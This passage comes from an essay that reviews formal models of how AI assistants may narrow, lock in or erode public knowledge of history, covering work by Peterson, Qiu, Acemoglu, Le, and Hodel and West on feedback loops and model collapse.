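The distance is 0 if the curves are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. People earn more the closer their sample brings public knowledge to the truth, so rare knowledge becomes more profitable when others neglect it. People can't know in advance what a sample will earn, so they estimate it from earlier rounds.

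After nine generations of ten rounds each, the distance between public knowledge and the truth was 0.09 when AI samples cost as much as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20 percent cheaper, and 0.40 when they were half price. The discounts therefore made the distance about 2.4 and 4.4 times as large. (Peterson gives 2.3 and 3.2, but the second figure doesn't match the distances.) The damage was smaller when people quickly noticed what rare knowledge was worth, and minimal when the AI covered the curve out to two standard deviations.

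Peterson's weakest assumption is that each new generation treats the public knowledge it inherits as all there is to know and searches only within that range. Without this assumption, the tails get thinner but the narrowing then stops. Real historians often look for what earlier generations ignored, because a new find can establish a career. But the assumption has precedents. Scribes neglected the works of the early Christian teacher Basilides, for example, and his ideas now survive only in texts that denounce him.

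The cutoff of 0.75 is also chosen, not measured. An AI that covers more of the curve does less harm, and most families of language models have given more varied answers over time.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Peterson's simulation shows knowledge narrowing, but it doesn't show people becoming sure of something false. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could become sure of something false. In its model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. In every round, each of them makes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement. Each person combines their measurement with the AI's latest estimate, and the AI combines its measurement with everyone's latest estimates.

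The people in the model treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier estimates, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their updated estimates and passes them back, and everyone counts the evidence again.

Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's estimate, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means accepting the other's estimate as exactly as reliable as it claims to be. The AI's confidence reaches each of the N − 1 people multiplied by λ₂ and returns from each of them multiplied by λ₁. One trip around the loop therefore multiplies it by

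(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this number is 1 or less, the new measurements eventually outweigh the double counting and everyone arrives at the truth. If it is more than 1, the confidence that comes from double counting grows like compound interest while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so early errors are never corrected. In simulations by Qiu and colleagues, groups approached the truth when the number was 0.9, but all 15 groups settled on a wrong value when it was 1.1.

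If the AI adds up its users' opinions as if each were separate evidence, lock-in gets easier as the number of users grows. With 100 people, weights of just over 0.1 are enough, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. With a million people, weights of just over 0.001 are enough, so lock-in looks almost inevitable for a popular assistant. If the AI uses its users' average opinion instead, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), the number of people cancels out, and lock-in requires λ₂ to be greater than 1. People would then have to trust the AI more than their own evidence. That may be rare when they judge a restaurant, but it is quite likely when they ask about a strike in 1919, because most of them have no evidence of their own.

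The result also doesn't show how wrong the permanent belief would be. That belief depends mostly on the early measurements, and if many people made them independently, their errors would nearly cancel out. The belief would be seriously false only if many people shared an error from the start, such as one spread by government propaganda.

Qiu and colleagues also used a language model to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority on four topics, including population decline. The group converged near one extreme on every topic. Because the same model simulated everyone, the result may reflect how the model simulates conversation more than how people change their minds.

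They then looked for a loss of variety in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 real conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT's models over a year. They measured how varied the users' messages were, focusing on ideas about morality, politics and religion:

| What they compared | Change in variety |
|---|---|
| Messages to GPT-4 over the year | Fell |
| Messages to GPT-3.5 over the year | Rose |
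| Trend before and after each of three version updates | Turned downward each time |
| The most active users, as they went through more updates | Fell on all six measures, but significantly on only two |

The rise among GPT-3.5 users is evidence against a general narrowing. Qiu and colleagues also call their findings preliminary. The messages show only what people wrote about, and someone who starts using a chatbot for office work may mention fewer political ideas without having changed any opinion.

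### Two communities and one AI

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, give people evidence only once, at the start. After that, people learn only from each other and from an AI, much as a society does after an event is over. Two equations describe each round:

a(t+1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) Σ αⱼ pⱼ(t)

pᵢ(t+1) = (1 − βᵢ) Σ Tᵢⱼ pⱼ(t) + βᵢ a(t)

In the first equation, a is the AI's answer and pⱼ is what person j believes. The training weight αⱼ is the share of person j's views in the AI's training data, and ρ is the share of its old answer that the AI keeps. In the second equation, Tᵢⱼ is the weight person i gives to person j in conversation, and βᵢ is how much person i relies on the AI. The AI's first answer is the weighted average of people's initial beliefs, and people talk once among themselves before they hear it.

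Suppose two communities of equal size disagree about how much of the blame for a war belongs to one of the countries that fought it. Community A says 0 percent and community B says 100 percent. In conversation, each community weights its own members' views at 0.9 and the other community's at 0.1. Without AI, they slowly converge on 50 percent.

Now add an AI whose training data contain four times as much text from A as from B, so the training weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Both communities rely on it with a weight of 0.3, and ρ is 0.5. The AI's first answer is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 100 = 20. After one conversation, A believes 10 and B believes 90. In the next round, A's belief becomes

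0.7 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90) + 0.3 × 20 = 18.6

Repeating these steps gives:

| Round | Community A | Community B | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 20 |
| 2 | 18.6 | 63.4 | 23 |
| 3 | 23.1 | 48.1 | 25.3 |
| 5 | 26.8 | 34.7 | 27.5 |
| Long run | 28.5 | 28.5 | 28.5 |

Both communities end up agreeing on about 28.5 because Community A published more, although nobody lied and the communities are the same size. If the training weights were equal, both would converge on 50 again.

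Acemoglu and colleagues treat the average of everyone's first evidence as the best available answer. This is reasonable if everyone was equally well informed, but not if one community lived through a massacre and the other heard about it from the government that committed it. Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that everyone's trust stays fixed, but members of community B might stop using an AI that kept contradicting what their grandparents had told them.

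### Fast updates and local sources

An AI can also correct an imbalance in influence. In one case of the same formal model, one community is twice as large as the other, and people are nine times as likely to be connected to someone from their own community as to someone from the other. Without AI, the larger community has two thirds of the people but about 78 percent of the influence on what everyone ends up believing. Giving the smaller community extra weight in the AI's training could offset this.

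Choosing the right weight is difficult because developers don't know exactly how separate the communities are or how much each relies on AI. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore asked whether any training weights would improve on conversation alone across a range of such conditions. They found that some do if the AI updates more slowly than a certain threshold, but practically none do if it updates faster. An AI that updates quickly learns from beliefs it has just influenced, which feeds any distortion back to its users.

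Slower updating isn't always better. In the example of the war, an AI that hardly updates would pull everyone toward its lopsided first answer of 20, while one that updates almost completely each round would lead them to about 30.5, which is closer to 50.

The researchers also compared a single AI shared by everyone with several local sources, such as specialized AI systems or local newspapers. Two communities each have first-hand evidence about a different topic, and each local source learns only from the community that knows its topic. The local sources improved beliefs about both topics compared with conversation alone. Replacing them with a single AI made beliefs about at least one topic worse, because the same training weights can't favor one community on the first topic and the other on the second.

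That result depends on the single AI using the same weights for every topic, but a real assistant could retrieve Korean sources for a question about the Gwangju uprising and Irish ones for a question about the famine of the 1840s. The result also depends on the local community being honest as well as informed. Croatian Wikipedia was a local source, but for years it gave a worse account of the Ustasha than outsiders did.

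### Good advice and less learning

AI could also reduce public knowledge even if all its answers were accurate and unslanted. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, start from the idea that people often learn about the world while solving a problem of their own. A woman who wants to know what her grandfather did in the war may have to learn how the army was organized, and she may explain it to others on a forum. If an AI names his unit and traces its movements in ten seconds, she gets her answer without learning how the army was organized, and she posts nothing on the forum.

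Let X be the precision of what the public knows in general, E the total effort that people put into learning, and λ how much that effort adds. The stock of general knowledge then changes according to

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λE(t)) + Σ²

Here Σ² (a single symbol, not a sum) is how much the world changes between generations, which makes old knowledge less accurate. Suppose X is 4, effort adds 1, and Σ² is 0.05. Then 1/5 + 0.05 = 0.25, so X stays at 4. If AI advice halves the effort, X falls to about 3.7 in the next generation and eventually settles at 2.9. In the full model X falls further, because people with less general knowledge gain less from studying their own problem and so make even less effort.

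This spiral can end with no general knowledge, but only under two conditions. First, effort must respond so strongly to rewards that a 10 percent drop in the reward for learning would reduce it by more than a third. Second, either the AI's advice must be more accurate than a certain threshold, or the society must have started with little general knowledge. If effort responds less strongly, better advice reduces general knowledge without wiping it out. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) criticizes popular summaries for presenting this conditional result as a mathematical guarantee. Nobody has measured how strongly people's effort to learn history responds to rewards.

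Acemoglu and colleagues find that moderately accurate advice can leave people better off in the long run, while very accurate advice leaves them worse off. They therefore suggest that regulators could deliberately make AI recommendations less precise. The public seems unlikely to accept a rule that makes an assistant less accurate about their family history. Better ways of sharing what people have learned help in every version of the model, and a good public archive or encyclopedia would help people share knowledge without making AI answers worse.

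### The missing grandmothers

In these equations, everyone in a generation is identical, lives for one period and learns only for personal benefit. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that real generations overlap, and that older people, teachers and senior professionals spend much of their time passing on what they know, even though this doesn't solve a problem of their own. Robbins takes the idea from the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, who argues that grandmothers past childbearing age shaped human evolution by helping to provide for their families.

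Robbins is right that this would change the result. Suppose such people always add 0.2 to public knowledge, a fifth of what everyone's effort added in the example above. Even if everybody else stopped learning, X would settle at about 1.9 instead of falling to zero, which would preserve almost half of the knowledge.

In the paper's model, the stock of general knowledge also no longer falls to zero if AI adds some new knowledge to it. The case of the 1808 sketchbook suggests that AI can already do this for history.

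But an extra source of knowledge only prevents complete collapse, and in the example the public still loses half of what it knew. The objection also depends on grandmothers and teachers continuing to contribute as before. A grandmother can't pass on a story if her grandchildren ask a chatbot instead, and a university may hire fewer historians if students stop taking their courses.

### When AI learns from AI

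AI systems themselves can lose knowledge over generations, because developers train new language models on a web that contains the output of older ones. Researchers call this model collapse. Peterson reproduces an early example in which a language model was given a passage about medieval church towers to continue. The first version wrote about church architecture, but the ninth generation, trained on its predecessors' output, produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

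Rare items disappear first. Suppose a name appears once in every 30,000 words, and a language model writes 30,000 words to train its successor. The chance that the name never appears in them is (1 − 1/30,000)^30,000, or about 37 percent. The successor then never learns the name and can't pass it on.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested this with very simple language models trained on Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. After twelve generations of training only on each other's text, the models had kept 20 percent of the rare words. They kept 49 percent when 10 percent of each generation's text was fresh human writing, and 75 percent when 30 percent was. When Le added each generation's text to all the earlier text instead of replacing it, the models lost no rare words.

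Developers can also keep the books and web pages they collected before chatbots existed, so a complete collapse is unlikely. They could still cause a partial loss by selecting text badly. In another of Le's experiments, each generation of a larger language model was trained only on the half of its predecessor's output to which the predecessor had assigned the highest probability. It kept 5 percent of the rare words, compared with 57 percent when Le kept a random half. Filtering for typical text could be more likely to remove Popov than random selection would be.

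New text has to come from people who find things out for themselves, and they may stop if asking an AI is easier. In Le's model, research always gives the right answer but takes effort equal to 30 percent of that answer's value. People switch to the AI as long as it is right more than 70 percent of the time. They then write less new text, and the AI's accuracy falls to 70 percent. If people could instead check an AI answer with effort equal to 5 percent of its value, and do the research only when the answer was wrong, accuracy would settle at about 93 percent. Le has not tested this part with real people, but it is a good argument for links that take readers straight to the relevant page of a document.

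Labeling AI-written text would not stop all the feedback. *RAG Collapse* (2026) points out that a writer may ask an assistant for ideas and then write the article without its help. A journalist could ask for the main causes of the Seattle general strike, get three, and explain them in original prose. Software that detects AI writing would not flag the article, and the next language model would learn those causes again as if from an independent human source.

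### Several models instead of one

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether a group of different language models would degrade less than a single one when trained repeatedly on their own output. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. After training, the copies wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided among them again for the next round of training. They measured how well the copies could predict real Wikipedia text.

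The single language model did best at first because it had all the data, but it deteriorated quickly. Over ten rounds, four copies gave the best average result. The group of 16 started badly but improved. The best number of copies rose with the number of rounds, and it reached 16 with a larger language model. Replacing 10 percent of the AI text with original text reduced the differences but led to much the same conclusion.

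Hodel and West explain that each copy has learned a different part of the original text, so the others can learn from its output. Using competing assistants doesn't guarantee this benefit, because their developers train them on many of the same websites. A language model trained on Ukrainian newspapers and local archives would add more than another general assistant would. But the copies in the experiment were tiny by current standards, and a model that predicts text well can still get history wrong.

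### An event that is over

These formal models differ in how new evidence arrives, which determines how well they fit history. Nobody can go back and count the students who marched to Tiananmen Square in 1989. Historians can still find a photograph, a diary or a police file, but only irregularly, and governments or families may decide which records survive.

In Qiu and colleagues' model, people measure the truth again in every round, so groups with little trust in the AI always reach it. For a past event, the measurements stop when the last witness dies. After that, distrusting the AI protects people from overconfidence but can't provide the evidence they lack.

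Lock-in also works differently when evidence comes from documents, because people don't treat every document as just one more measurement. If they did, and borrowed confidence grew by 10 percent a round, a document that turned up after 50 rounds would have less than 1 percent of the weight it would have had at the start. But when the Soviet Union admitted responsibility for the Katyn massacre in 1990, that admission counted for more than decades of denials, because the government had strong reasons not to make it.

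The model of learning effort fits a past event least well. General knowledge (X) declines in it only because the world keeps changing, and the events of 1940 don't change. If the rate of change (Σ²) is zero, X never falls, however little effort people make. The model also assumes that each generation passes on everything it knows, but real societies forget when witnesses die and nobody reads the files. The equation would need a term for this forgetting, such as the decay of attention in the formula by Candia-Castro-Vallejos and colleagues.

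The two communities arguing about a war are closer to real collective memory, because they receive evidence once and afterward only talk, but they have no archive. Suppose a reliable document shows that the right answer is 50, and both communities give it a weight of 1 percent in every round. Their beliefs would move from 28.5 toward 50, covering half the distance in about 110 rounds and eventually nearly all of it. In this model, even slight attention to the evidence prevents lock-in if it is permanent. A forged document that people never questioned would pull them away from the truth in the same way.

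In Peterson's model, public knowledge contains only the 100 latest samples, which makes it more like Aleida Assmann's canon than her archive. Peterson argues that material in an archive is useless if everyone thinks it isn't worth looking for. But this holds only if searching remains laborious, and AI now makes some searches much easier, as it did with the sketchbook. AI can therefore make knowledge in the tails of the curve easier to find, as well as knowledge in the middle.

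The best account of a past event can change, and Le's simulations suggest that AI could be slow to adopt a new one. Le compared two ways an AI could answer when 5 percent of facts change in each generation. An AI that repeats each version as often as it appears in its training text needs about 12 percent of that text to be fresh to stay 70 percent accurate. An AI that always gives the majority version needs 32 percent. A historian's correction starts as one page against thousands of copies of the old account, so an assistant that relies on its training data may keep repeating the old account for years. An assistant that searches the web could find the correction the day it appears.
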